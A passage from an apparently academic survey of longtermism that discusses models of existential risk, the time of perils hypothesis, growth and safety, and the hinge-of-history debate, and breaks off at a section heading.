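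These results change the cost per life saved in the earlier AI safety example, where a billion dollars averts 1% of a 0.1% risk from AI, or 1 in 100,000. Suppose that each century contains ten billion lives and has a total existential risk of 20% from all causes. Getting through this century is then worth 5 × 10¹⁰ lives, so the money saves 500,000 lives in expectation, at $2,000 each. That is still cheaper than bednets, at $4,100 per life, but by a factor of two instead of four thousand. If the total risk were 0.2% per century, the cost per life would be $20.

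But if AI itself accounts for almost all of the 20%, and the billion dollars still averts 1% of the risk from AI, saving a life costs only $10. In general, the gain is *fv* multiplied by the share of total risk that comes from the danger being reduced. Pessimism about that danger therefore doesn't weaken the case for reducing it, but pessimism about the others does. The model also leaves out cost, which may be lower for a neglected danger if nobody has yet taken the easy precautions.

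### Growing value and lasting protection

Assuming that every century has the same value may underestimate the future, because later centuries could contain more people, living longer and better lives. *High risk, low reward* therefore also considers futures in which the *N*th century is worth *N* times as much as the present one (linear growth), *N*² times (quadratic) or *N*³ times (cubic). Cubic growth roughly describes a civilisation that spreads through space at a steady speed in every direction. The table gives the value of a 10% relative reduction in this century's risk.

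| Growth in value | *r* = 20% | *r* = 2% | *r* = 0.2% | *r* = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* | 500*v* |
| Quadratic | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* | 5 million *v* |
| Cubic | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* | 75 billion *v* |

Growth raises the value of safety at every level of risk, but far more when the risk is low. This is because growth puts most of the value in later centuries, which humanity is unlikely to reach if the risk is high. The gain is *fv*/*r* under linear growth and *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*² under quadratic growth. The cut is therefore worth 100 times as much at a risk of 0.2% as at 20% under linear growth, about 11,000 times as much under quadratic growth and over a million times as much under cubic growth.

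Thorstad considers 4.5*v* modest, but at ten billion lives per century it is 45 billion lives, which is modest only compared with figures like 10²⁴. He is arguing against the claim that safety has astronomical value, and a pessimist could give up that claim and still think a two-point fall in risk is worth a very large sum. The growth rows also make the pessimist's case look stronger than it is, because they assume that growth starts immediately. If the first ships left in a thousand years, a constant risk of 20% per century would give humanity only an 11% chance of surviving until then.

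Another way to raise the value of safety is to make it last. Removing all risk for the next *N* centuries adds only *N* × *v*, since the danger then returns to its old level. Cutting the risk by a fraction *f* in this century and every later one is worth

*f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*.

If the risk is 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth only five ninths of *v*, because the remaining 18% risk is still enough to end most histories quickly. A permanent 90% cut is worth 45*v*, a 99.9% cut is worth almost 5,000*v*, and the value grows without limit as *f* approaches one. Cutting risk can therefore have astronomical value even when the risk is high today, but only if someone can almost eliminate the risk and keep it that low.

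No generation can keep existential risk low over the long run by itself. If humanity wants an average risk of one in a million per century and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it. Each of them would make the whole sacrifice its own restraint requires but receive only a tiny part of the benefit, and earlier generations can't punish later ones that defect. Ord accepts that this problem is serious and has suggested a constitution for humanity that would give each successive generation a smaller share of a fixed budget of existential risk, though later generations would still have to choose to obey it.

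### Three corrections to published estimates

Thorstad (2023) used this reasoning to revise estimates that longtermists had published, in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, which appeared in the journal *Ethics* as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024). The alleged mistakes are confusing cumulative risk with risk per century, ignoring background risk, and assuming that population will stay near the maximum that resources can support.

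In a 2013 paper, Bostrom imagined one billion people living on Earth for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives in total. He concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would be worth at least 10⁸ lives. This is right if the 10⁻⁸ is a cut in cumulative risk, the probability that an existential catastrophe happens at some point in the whole billion years. But people alive now mostly influence the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few. If the risk per century is *r*, the probability of surviving all ten million centuries is (1 − *r*)^10,000,000. For that probability to reach even 10⁻⁸, *r* must fall to about 1.8 in a million, around 100,000 times below the pessimists' estimates for this century. If someone takes 10⁻⁸ off this century's risk alone, and later centuries stay at 20%, the constant-risk model gives a benefit of 10⁻⁸ × 5 × 10⁹,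 or 50 lives, which is about two million times smaller than Bostrom's figure.

Background risk is the risk from every danger other than the one someone is working to reduce. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie left it out in 2017, when they estimated the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for a million years, so extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ years of life. One of their three models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad adds background risk to the calculation, for a total risk of 20% per century, and gets $7,100 to $20,000, about 400 times as much.

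Even that figure assumes that the programme lowers biological risk in every future century. If it lowers risk only in this century, the cost per year of life rises by another factor of five, to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. Together, the two corrections reduce the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness by a little over three orders of magnitude.

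At a more optimistic total risk of 1% per century, background risk makes no difference to the estimate, but limiting the programme's effect to this century still makes saving a year of life 100 times as expensive. The biosecurity programme would be less cost-effective than global health spending at that risk too.

In a footnote, Thorstad also makes a technical criticism that deserves more attention. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the probability of catastrophe and the length of the future separately, then multiplied the two. But the higher the risk, the shorter the future is likely to be. If someone gives equal credence to constant risks of 20% and 0.2%, the average risk is 10.1% and the average value of getting through the century is 252.5*v*. Multiplying these averages gives about 25*v* as the value of removing the risk. The correct value is *v*, since removing the risk is worth *v*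 in both cases, so this error alone inflates the value of safety about 25 times.

### Falling fertility

Longtermist population estimates are mostly based on how many people a planet or a galaxy could support. For most of history, this would have predicted the actual population fairly well, because populations grew until food ran short. But people in industrial societies choose to have fewer children than their societies could feed. Global fertility fell from over five births per woman in 1965 to about 2.3 in the United Nations figures for 2022 that Thorstad uses. If the rate stays below roughly two, a population shrinks in the long run.

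The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculated how many people would ever be born if the world settled at 1.66 births per woman. According to Thorstad, they found no more than twenty to thirty billion, even with no risk of extinction. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill had pictured ten billion people per century for 500 million years, or 5 × 10¹⁶ lives. Thirty billion is about six orders of magnitude below MacAskill's figure and three and a half below the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴. Using it instead of the restricted estimate raises the cost of saving a future life through the AI spending from $1 to about $3,300.

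The losses from falling fertility overlap with those from a high extinction risk because both shorten the same future, though Thorstad stresses that his corrections are stronger in combination. If fertility settles at 1.66, most of the remaining births come within the next three centuries. On a rough calculation with thirty-year generations, adding an extinction risk of 20% per century would reduce the number of remaining births by only about a quarter. Subtracting six orders of magnitude for falling fertility and another six for extinction therefore counts much of the loss twice.

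Population decline also changes Parfit's comparison of the two wars. If later births are proportional to the number of people alive, a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity also prevents a tenth of all future births, so extinction is only ten times worse. Preventing wars and famines that nobody expects to cause extinction could then matter nearly as much as preventing extinction, and raising the birth rate could matter more than either.

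But a forecast that holds one fertility rate fixed for centuries is fragile, because groups that have many children could grow as a share of the population and eventually reverse the decline. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling rapidly even in these groups, that children only partly inherit their parents' attitudes to family size, and that the reversal would take many centuries, during which norms could change again. He is equally sceptical that technology will reverse the decline, since birth rates fell while washing machines, disposable nappies and fertility treatment were being introduced. These points make a quick recovery doubtful, but they don't establish that births will stay below replacement until nobody is left, which the estimate of thirty billion assumes.

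The objection also does not depend entirely on a shrinking population. Thorstad applies it to a model by Tarsney in which humanity begins to settle the stars after a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, a million dollars spent on survival does more good than the same sum spent on global health if the later extinction risk is below 1.34% per century. Thorstad then supposes that settlers take a thousand years to fill each planet before they travel five light years to the next. This slows expansion by a factor of twenty, and spending on survival does more good only if the risk stays below 0.145% per century.

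### Replies

Thorstad presents as surprising the claim that high estimates of risk weaken the case for reducing it. In comments on *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord points out that he had already said this in *The Precipice*. He also objects to the word "mistakes", because Thorstad accepts the expected-value calculation and disputes only its empirical assumptions. The objection is fair for Bostrom's estimate, but multiplying the averages of quantities that move in opposite directions is an error whatever the assumptions.

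Ord's main reply is that Bostrom needed only some chance that risk will fall to one or two in a million per century and stay there. The intervention itself need not cause that fall, because getting humanity through the present century preserves the chance that it happens for other reasons. Risks that low occur in nature. The nautilus, a shelled relative of the squid, belongs to a family that has survived for about 500 million years. A 1 in 400 chance that humanity lasts as long would by itself give an expected future of 1.25 million years, more than Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed.

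As this reply shows, the real disagreement is about whether today's estimated risk will continue. Thorstad's corrections are large if it does and much smaller if it might not. Ord thinks it would be more contentious to assume that risk stays high, and another participant in the discussion asked him why. The nautilus shows that a lineage can survive natural risks for a very long time, but it has never had to survive its own technology, which pessimists think is the source of most of the risk.

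The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog agrees that a small credence in a safe future is enough, but *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025) also gives an argument that doesn't require the risk to fall. An advanced civilisation might create so much welfare per century that even a short future would be immensely valuable. The constant-risk model allows for this because it limits only the number of centuries humanity can expect. Suppose the risk stays at 20% and, a thousand years from now, the population jumps to 10¹⁹ lives per century, the earlier figure for a settled Solar System. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 10¹⁷ lives instead of 10⁹.

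As with pure time preference, however, the jump in population must come soon. If it takes ten thousand years, the chance of reaching it is about one in five billion, and the larger population adds only about 200 million lives to the value of the same cut. A pessimist who relies on this argument has as much reason to hurry settlement as to make the present safer. The pessimist must also explain why the population would grow a billionfold when people in rich countries are having fewer children. The most likely explanation is digital minds, which their makers could design to multiply, and Thorstad agrees that falling fertility makes them more important to the longtermist case.

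### When risk and value both change

These disputes all concern how risk and value change over time, but the original model doesn't let either vary freely. Arvo Muñoz Morán of the research organisation Rethink Priorities extended it in *How bad would human extinction be?* (2023) and in a technical report, *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*. He measured time in years instead of centuries, so the model could represent both a law that parliament repeals after five years and an asteroid shield that works for thousands of years. He then combined four paths for risk with five paths for value.

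One worked example starts with an annual risk of about 0.22%, or 20% per century. After a hundred years the risk drops to 0.01% per year, and the universe ends after ten thousand years. Halving the risk for the first five years raises the expected length of the future from 5,117 years to 5,145, a gain of 28.6 years. If the risk never dropped, the same cut would add about 2.5 years.

The next table shows Muñoz Morán's results for a much smaller effort, which cuts the risk by one ten-thousandth of its original level for five years. The unit is the value of one year of the world as it was in 2023. Logistic growth is a rapid rise that levels off at a very high ceiling.

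| Path of risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Gradually declining | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |
| High, then low for good | 0.009 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.007 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |

For the same proportional cut in risk over the same five years, the values range from about four hours of the present world to longer than recorded history. The logistic column supports the point about a sudden jump in value, since safety is worth a lot there even when the risk never falls. The gradual decline that Muñoz Morán modelled makes surprisingly little difference. A second dangerous period lowers the value by only about a fifth, so a pessimist can admit that danger may return once without giving up much of that value.

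A cut in risk is worth more the longer it lasts, but with diminishing returns. If risk and value stay constant, extending the cut from one year to fifty multiplies its worth by 47, while extending it from 500 years to 2,000 increases it by less than half. Muñoz Morán doubts that protection often lasts beyond fifty years, because politics and technology change and because somebody else might have taken the same precaution a little later. Rethink Priorities concludes that reducing risk has vast value only in certain scenarios, each of which depends on many assumptions.

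How value changes over time affects these figures most. If value grows cubically instead of staying constant, the five-year effort is worth about 680 times as much when risk stays constant and about six million times as much when risk falls for good. A lasting fall in risk multiplies the effort's worth by about 18 if value stays constant and by about 160,000 if value grows cubically. The highest figures therefore require both rapid growth and an end to the present danger. Someone who is pessimistic about this century can defend such figures most easily by holding that risk will later drop to a lasting low level, known as the time of perils hypothesis.

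## Is the coming century a critical period?

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that intelligent species would eventually learn how to destroy themselves. Some would limit their use of this knowledge and survive what he called the time of perils, and the rest would die out. The time of perils hypothesis applies this idea to humanity.

The time of perils hypothesis is easily confused with the separate claim that people alive now have unusual influence over the whole future. Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that we live during the hinge of history, and philosophers have adopted his phrase for this second claim. A century can be dangerous without being a hinge. If its outcome depends on facts that nobody can change, such as how easy a future weapon is to build, the people living through it have a great deal at stake but little influence. Governments in a safe century could still have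 unusual influence if they wrote a constitution that no later generation could amend. The time of perils hypothesis matters for how much survival is worth, while the hinge claim matters for whether to act now or leave the work to people later.

### A short danger and a long safety

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an early version of *High risk, low reward*, gave the hypothesis a precise form. Suppose that existential risk is *r* in each of the next *N* centuries, counting this one, and *s* in every century after that. Each century that humanity survives is worth *v*. By the same sum as in the constant-risk model, the safe future that follows the danger is worth *V* = *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* then gains

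*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *V*.

The first term is the gain during the dangerous centuries, and it never exceeds *v*. Any astronomical value must come from the second term, which is the product of three factors: the increase in the chance of surviving this century, *fr*; the chance of then surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1); and the value of the safe future that follows, *V*.

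The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10% cut in a 20% risk. The last row applies his formula to a much safer future.

| Risk per century after the danger | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |
| One in a million | 16,000*v* | 8,200*v* | 2,700*v* | 290*v* | 0.5*v* |

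With a later risk of 0.1%, the cut is worth 16*v* if the danger lasts two centuries. If it lasts twenty, the cut is worth only 0.4*v*, because the chance of surviving the other nineteen centuries is 1.4%. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces the danger for a weekend and can then expect a long life, so it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving until Monday. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever precautions they take, so they would do better to enjoy their remaining days.

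As the time of perils gets longer, reducing existential risk loses its astronomical value well before bednets become the better buy. The $1 billion of AI safety spending that lowers absolute risk by 1 in 100,000 saves lives at $2,000 each if total risk stays at 20% per century forever. The cost per life falls to about $520 if the risk drops to 0.1% per century after twenty centuries, and to about $12 if it drops after two.

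The hypothesis also affects whether pessimism strengthens the case for sacrifice. If only this century is dangerous, the value of a 10% cut in risk rises in proportion to the risk, so pessimists about the present have more reason than optimists to make sacrifices for safety. If the danger lasts *N* centuries, with a risk of *r* in each, the value of the cut is proportional to *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1), which is greatest when *r* equals 1/*N*. That is a risk of 50% per century for a danger lasting two centuries and 5% for one lasting twenty. Above that level, more pessimism lowers the value of the cut.

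The argument can hold even if the present risk is low. Suppose the risk is 0.01% this century and one in a million in every century afterwards. The safe future is then worth about a million centuries, and removing this century's risk raises the chance of reaching it by 1 in 10,000. The gain is about 100*v*, or a trillion lives at ten billion per century. If the risk stayed at 0.01% forever, removing it for one century would be worth only *v*. When the danger lasts one century, removing it is worth roughly *r*/*s* centuries, so the ratio of present to later risk matters more than either figure alone. Someone who thinks Ord's one in six is absurdly high can still accept the argument if they expect later centuries to be far safer than this one.

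However, a forecast of risk can fall without creating any of this value, which depends on the danger itself falling, as it does under the time of perils hypothesis. The person who gives equal credence to a permanent risk of 20% and a permanent risk of 0.2% has an average estimate of 10.1% for this century. If humanity survives twenty centuries, the 20% hypothesis will seem very unlikely, and the average will have dropped to about 0.4%. But the world will be no safer, and removing the current century's risk will still be worth one century on either hypothesis.

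### How dangerous is this century?

Ord's 2020 estimate of one in six was a sum of guesses about separate dangers over the next hundred years. He put the existential risk from unaligned AI (systems whose goals differ from ours) at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, from unforeseen technologies at about 1 in 30, from climate change and nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 each, and from all natural hazards together at 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of the estimated risk is therefore man-made, and more than half comes from unaligned AI.

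In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said none of these figures had moved far. Climate risk had fallen because emissions were clearly not following the worst path and scientists had narrowed their estimate of the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear risk had withdrawn. He called the picture for pandemics and AI mixed. Ord points out that part of the fall in climate risk came from a discovery about how the atmosphere had always behaved. The rest came from lower emissions, which, unlike the discovery, are evidence that humanity can make itself safer.

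Other estimates differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 1%. In September 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI would turn out very badly at 25%. He stated no method for this figure, which covers outcomes that may fall short of existential catastrophe. The distinction matters because, according to Rethink Priorities, tournament participants thought AI ten to a hundred times less likely to cause extinction than a lesser catastrophe.

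None of these estimates has a track record, and the gap between 1% and 25% gives no reason to trust the midpoint. But they matter less to the argument for safety than their prominence suggests, because they cover only the present century. Raising the estimate from 1% to 25% makes removing this century's danger 25 times as valuable, while lowering the assumed risk in each later century from 0.1% to one in a million makes it a thousand times as valuable.

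### Growing wiser

Pessimists usually blame new technology for the present danger. Future technology will presumably be more powerful, which by itself suggests that risk will rise. They therefore need some reason to think humanity will learn to control what it invents.

Sagan argued that we are in danger because our power has outgrown our wisdom, and that we will be safe once our wisdom catches up. Ord develops this idea by treating humanity as a single young agent that could acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity even if individual people changed little. Humanity might reach what he calls existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. In his 2024 talk, he said that humanity could make substantial progress towards it over decades through treaties and institutions, which would keep the dangerous period short.

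Thorstad objects that nobody has explained how virtues would reduce risk by the necessary factor. For example, he argues that a country with 5% of the world's people has reason to care about 5% of the harm that a global catastrophe would do to those alive, so uniting all countries could make safety at most twenty times as important to whoever decides. Even if risk fell in the same proportion, from 20% to 1% per century, a 10% cut now would be worth no more than about 2*v*. As for patience, some governments have appointed commissioners for future generations, but voters would probably reject a state that was far more patient than they were.

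The limit of twenty is too strict because it measures how much more a united world would care about safety, rather than how much safer it would be. Some dangers exist only because states are rivals. A world without rival states would face no risk of great-power war, even if its citizens cared little about posterity. Whether such a world is likely is a separate question. Ord had expected a clear and present danger to bring people together, and Covid did so for a few months before the response split along national and political lines. Spending to prepare for the next pandemic was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. More encouragingly, both countries have set up institutes for AI safety, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risk in 2023. These steps are real progress, but they fall far short of a thousandfold reduction in risk.

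### Growing richer

Economic growth could eventually reduce existential risk even if people become no wiser. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare, and they have better lives to lose. Aschenbrenner (2020) argues in *Existential risk and growth* that both changes should make them willing to give up more consumption for safety, so risk may rise while a society is poor and fall once it is rich. Economists call a curve of this shape a Kuznets curve and have proposed one for pollution.

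In Aschenbrenner's model, workers produce either consumption goods, which increase the risk, or safety goods, which reduce it. Thorstad replied that the main dangers come from technology, not consumption. People do not risk an engineered pandemic by buying more shoes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model to make technology the source of the danger. Let *A* be the level of technology, which sets the most that people could consume, and let *x* be the share of this that they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, for instance by paying for disease surveillance or by banning a profitable but dangerous process. The annual risk is

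*h* = *k* × *A*^*a* × *x*^*b*,

where *k*, *a* and *b* are positive constants and *b* is larger than both *a* and 1. If people change nothing, the risk grows with technology. If they hold consumption steady and put all further growth into safety, it falls.

A planner now chooses *x* at each moment to maximise expected welfare. At first people are poor, so the best choice is to consume everything and let the risk rise. Once people are rich enough, the planner gives up a growing share of output and the risk declines. Consumption still grows, but more slowly than technology would allow.

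Whether the risk declines fast enough depends on *η*, the elasticity of marginal utility from the Ramsey formula. Under the best policy, the welfare gained from a 1% rise in consumption must equal the expected loss from the added danger. If *η* is above 1, there is a limit to how much welfare consumption can add to a life. The value of civilisation therefore levels off, while the benefit of another 1% of consumption shrinks towards zero. The risk the planner accepts then falls exponentially, and humanity has some chance of never suffering a man-made catastrophe. If *η* is exactly 1, another 1% of consumption always adds the same welfare. The risk then falls only in inverse proportion to time, and over time it still adds up to eventual catastrophe with probability one. If *η* is below 1, the risk settles at a level above zero.

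Whether humanity can survive indefinitely in this model therefore depends on *η*, a parameter economists disagree about. It can with Nordhaus's value of 2 but not with Stern's value of 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate. In their simulation, which starts in 1949, the risk is 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. Humanity's chance of long-run survival from today is then 65%. They took the 0.1% from Stern to calibrate the model, so the 65% illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

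The simulation's planner discounts the future at 2% a year, so the simulation doesn't assume that people will learn to care about the distant future, which was the weak point of the appeal to patience. But it does assume a single planner who acts for everyone. Safety from extinction is a global public good, because each country bears the full burden of its own restraint and receives a fraction of the benefit, so each would prefer that the others hold back instead. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) repeats this worry about coordination and adds one about timing. If advanced AI locked in society's priorities before people had recognised the danger from growth, the shift towards safety might never come.

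The assumption that more spending can always buy enough safety is also doubtful. Stockpiled food would help some people through an asteroid winter, but full protection requires the ability to deflect large asteroids. Ord and others oppose developing this ability because the same technology could steer an asteroid towards the Earth. Thorstad uses this case to show that safety research can itself be dangerous. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of the 2020 model, calls the model's equation for risk a vast simplification and finds its conclusions not very robust.

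Actual spending gives the argument modest support. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the rising share of spending that goes on health and the sharp increase in research on alternative energy. Health spending is weak evidence, though, since most of it protects the person who pays or their fellow citizens. Clean energy is a closer parallel because its benefits cross borders. Ord estimated that the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates what people sacrifice for safety, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of precautions against smaller disasters. They are probably right, but some of the richest societies in history spent little on biodefence after Covid, when they had just seen what a pandemic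 could do.

The model also implies that, if danger comes from the level of technology, faster progress reduces overall risk, because it shortens the time spent at each dangerous level and brings forward the date when people can afford more safety. In the simulation, jumping ahead ten years raises the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Stopping at today's level of technology would keep the risk at 0.1% a year until catastrophe eventually came. Aschenbrenner therefore concludes, in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, that stagnation is risky and growth leads to safety.

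The result changes if each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster, however quickly the next one follows. With no change in policy, speeding up then brings the same risks sooner without changing their total, while stopping altogether avoids the risks that remain. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Their conclusion is about speeding up technology in general. Developing vaccines early and delaying the tools for engineering pathogens might well reduce risk more than changing the speed of both.

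### Spreading out

Sagan held that every surviving civilisation must settle space to stay alive, and Elon Musk has given the same reason for wanting a colony on Mars. The argument can look compelling because, if ten self-sufficient worlds each faced an independent 20% risk of destruction per century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be about one in ten million, and the survivors could resettle the others.

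Settling other planets reduces extinction risk only to the extent that the risks to each planet are independent. An asteroid or a supervolcano strikes one planet, so settlement would protect humanity very well against natural hazards. But on Ord's figures, natural hazards make up less than a thousandth of the risk this century, and the larger dangers could spread between planets. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from an AI able to take over the Earth, or from people able to infect everyone on it. If each century carried a 1% chance of a catastrophe that destroyed every settlement, the total risk per century would never fall below 1%, however many worlds humanity settled.

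Spreading across many light years would eventually make a civilisation safer. Nothing travels faster than light, so it could have years of warning before trouble arrived from another star. This makes it plausible that the very distant future will be safe. But the protection is probably millennia away, so it gives little reason to expect the danger to be short. By the table above, a danger that lasts twenty centuries already removes most of the value that later safety would give to action now. Settlement may also add risks of its own, such as wars between worlds.

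### Safety through advanced AI

Thorstad's paper sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the time of perils, because the question is too large for it. This is a serious omission. Wisdom, wealth and settlement all seem likely to work slowly, whereas an AI powerful enough to control other dangers might do so within decades. It could in principle satisfy both of Thorstad's conditions, a short period of danger and a very low risk afterwards. Many people who worry about AI think, roughly, that an AI with the wrong goals could destroy humanity, but that an aligned one, which reliably does what its makers or humanity as a whole intend, could protect humanity from every other danger.

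In *Charting the precipice* (2023), David Bernard of Rethink Priorities divided this view into eighteen premises. Six concern the present danger, five the fall in risk, five the size and goodness of the future, and two the moral theory behind the calculation. For the risk to fall, an aligned AI must be able to deal with the other existential risks and stop any misaligned AI built later. It must also stay aligned indefinitely, never come under the control of bad actors, and never be defeated by an unforeseen danger.

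Each of these could fail. If biotechnology comes to favour attackers over defenders, an AI might have to monitor everyone on Earth to prevent a catastrophe, and people might not accept that. An AI might predict a supervolcanic eruption and reduce the damage but be unable to prevent it. War between great powers could become more likely if AI speeds up an arms race. Success could also be dangerous, because a system strong enough to prevent every catastrophe for millions of years might be strong enough to make a tyranny permanent, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

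As an illustration, Bernard supposes that all eighteen premises are necessary, independent and equally likely. If each is 50% likely, the chance that all are true is 0.00038%, and at 75% each it is 0.56%. (At 90% each it would be 15%.) He does not defend these figures, but he thinks a low credence is reasonable and that someone who relies on this case alone must base their decisions on chances below 1%.

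Multiplying the premises' probabilities probably gives too low a figure. The premises are not independent, since an AI able to neutralise engineered viruses would also be more likely to cope with a misaligned rival. Some are also unnecessary. Five of the six premises about the present danger describe how misaligned AI could come to disempower humanity. If one of them is false, there is less risk to remove, but survival is worth just as much, and the low-risk case above shows that the argument can still hold. Multiplying only the five premises about the fall in risk gives about 3% if each has a probability of 50%, and 24% if each has a probability of 75%.

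A 3% credence in a lasting fall in risk is enough to greatly increase the value of safety. Suppose the alternative is a permanent risk of 20% per century, and that a successful AI would reduce the risk to one in a million per century after two dangerous centuries. The 10% cut is then worth about 500*v* in expectation instead of 0.1*v*. At a credence of 0.00038%, the possibility of a lasting fall would add only about 0.06*v*. The value of safety therefore depends heavily on whether our credence should be a few per cent or a few in a million. Bernard's list shows how much has to go right, but it gives little reason for a credence as low as a few in a million.

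### Are we at the hinge of history?

Some philosophers think there is a general argument for being suspicious of any claim that our own time is special. William MacAskill gave the best-known version in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020). He defines a time as more influential if an altruist who cares about the long run can do more good by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time. The hinge of history is the most influential time of all. He accepts that the present would be the hinge if the time of perils hypothesis were true, or if people were about to lock in the values that will govern the future.

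MacAskill then argues that, before we look at the evidence, our century is very unlikely to be the most influential one. If humanity lasts a million centuries and we have no idea which is the most influential, the chance that it is ours is one in a million. To reach even odds, we would need evidence about a million times more likely to appear if ours is the most influential century than if it isn't. He doubts that the evidence is that strong. He also argues that people's ability to shape the long run has grown over time. Someone in 1600 who wanted to help the distant future would hardly have known where to start. If the trend continues, our successors will be better placed to do this than we are.

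Ord replied that the prior shouldn't treat every century alike. Extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once, and after either, little is left to decide. The decisive time is therefore more likely to come early in a possible history of a million centuries than late. Under a standard rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, an event that hasn't happened in *n* periods has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. The chance for this century is then about 1 in 2,000 if we count the 2,000 or so centuries of *Homo sapiens*, or about 1 in 100 if we count only the hundred or so since farming began. Evidence can overcome odds like these much more easily than odds of one in a million.

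The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen has criticised both of MacAskill's arguments and pointed out ambiguities in his definition of influence. Earlier, in *Doomsday Rings Twice* (2019), he showed that a low prior can cast doubt on other assumptions besides the hinge claim. If it is improbable that we are among the most important people who will ever live, we could expect fewer people after us, since being pivotal would be no great coincidence if history had only twenty centuries left. We could also lose confidence that we can affect the long run at all. Neither response helps longtermists, whose case requires both a vast future and some ability to affect it.

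Ord has the stronger argument about the prior, because we know something about our place in history: everyone still lives on one planet, and if humanity does last a million centuries, ours is among the first. We don't know how likely such an early century is to be decisive, and we can't work that out from a prior that treats all centuries alike. MacAskill's argument from growing influence is harder to dismiss. If this century's risk is 0.01%, people in 2200 will almost certainly exist, and they will probably know more than we do and have more to spend. The argument is weaker if the risk is one in six, since the people who could have done better may never be born.

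Existential safety can be worth a great deal even if this century is not the most influential. In the low-risk example, removing the present risk is worth a hundred centuries, even if a later generation will face a choice worth a thousand. How this century compares with later ones matters mainly for deciding whether to spend money on safety now or save it for people who could use it better.

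## Can a very small chance of a vast future outweigh a certain good now?

Much of the expected value in the longtermist argument comes from outcomes that even its defenders consider unlikely, such as the settlement of the Milky Way or a lasting end to existential risk. Present spending is also unlikely to avert an existential catastrophe. On the lower bound used earlier, a billion dollars spent on AI safety has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting one. Anyone who prefers that spending to bednets must be willing to act on the product of a huge value and a tiny probability.

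Greaves and MacAskill regard the reliance on tiny probabilities as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They imagine choosing between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option, but whoever takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die for nothing. Fanaticism is the view that any chance, however small, of a large enough good outweighs any certain finite good. Many people who are otherwise content to maximise expected value reject fanaticism.

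Bostrom illustrated the problem with a 2009 story called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to repay you many times over. Suppose you think there is a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth. Handing over the wallet has the higher expected value once he promises more than a trillion times what it is worth. If you lower your estimate to one in a quadrillion, he can multiply the promise by a thousand. The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any earthly loss, but the mugger only has to promise a finite reward.

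### The devil's tickets

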